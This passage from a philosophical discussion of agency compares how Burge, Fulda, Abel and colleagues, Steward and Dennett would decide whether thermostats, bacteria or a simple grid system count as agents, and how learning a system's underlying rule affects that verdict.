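Burge's answer on the thermostat follows from his question, which concerns what whole organisms do. That focus is reasonable for studying the origins of perception, but it gives no reason to exclude a machine that someone thinks is an agent. Fulda does give a reason, which is where the goal comes from. Abel and colleagues can reproduce either answer by choosing a suitable standard, and can explain why intelligent people have long disagreed about thermostats. But saying that the answer depends on the standard does not yet settle the question for anyone who has to decide whether a system is an agent.

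The first step in resolving a disagreement between two observers is to check whether they are using the same standard. The two biologists with the simulation may not be. If one requires a cell to learn from the effects of its own movements and the other requires only that it steer toward something it needs, they disagree about what "agent" means, as Abel and colleagues would expect. If both adopt the ecological account, they can still disagree about the facts. One might say that the cells are seeking sugar, and the other that they are avoiding acid that happens to be stronger on the far side of the dish. They can settle this by changing the acid and the sugar separately. Most disagreements about bacteria probably involve both the meaning of the word and the facts.

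If an account places agency in the system itself, everyone can agree about whether something is an agent and still be wrong. Steward's view is a strong version of this, since findings in physics could refute the belief that dogs act. Dennett's real patterns are an intermediate case. They can exist unnoticed, but describing them in terms of goals is worthwhile partly because observers cannot calculate everything.

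The effect of learning the algorithm is the most revealing of the three tests. In the 4 by 4 grid, the odds favoured an agent description until a 12-bit rule was discovered, and then turned against it, although the system moved exactly as before. If agency is a property of the system, discovering the rule changed only the evidence, not whether the system is an agent. If goals are instead judged by their usefulness to the observer, whether the system counts as an agent can change, because the goal is no longer useful to her once she knows the rule.

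Learning how a system works can also reveal facts that matter on any of these accounts. Suppose a biologist discovers that a cell's movement toward sugar comes entirely from one receptor and one flagellum. Burge would then have reason to attribute the movement to that subsystem rather than to the whole cell. If she also found that the cell could not respond in any other way when conditions changed, Fulda would have to withdraw the claim that it chooses from a repertoire in pursuit of a goal. Their verdicts would change because the movement depends on one subsystem and the cell has no alternatives, not because the biologist could now write the cell's behaviour as an algorithm.
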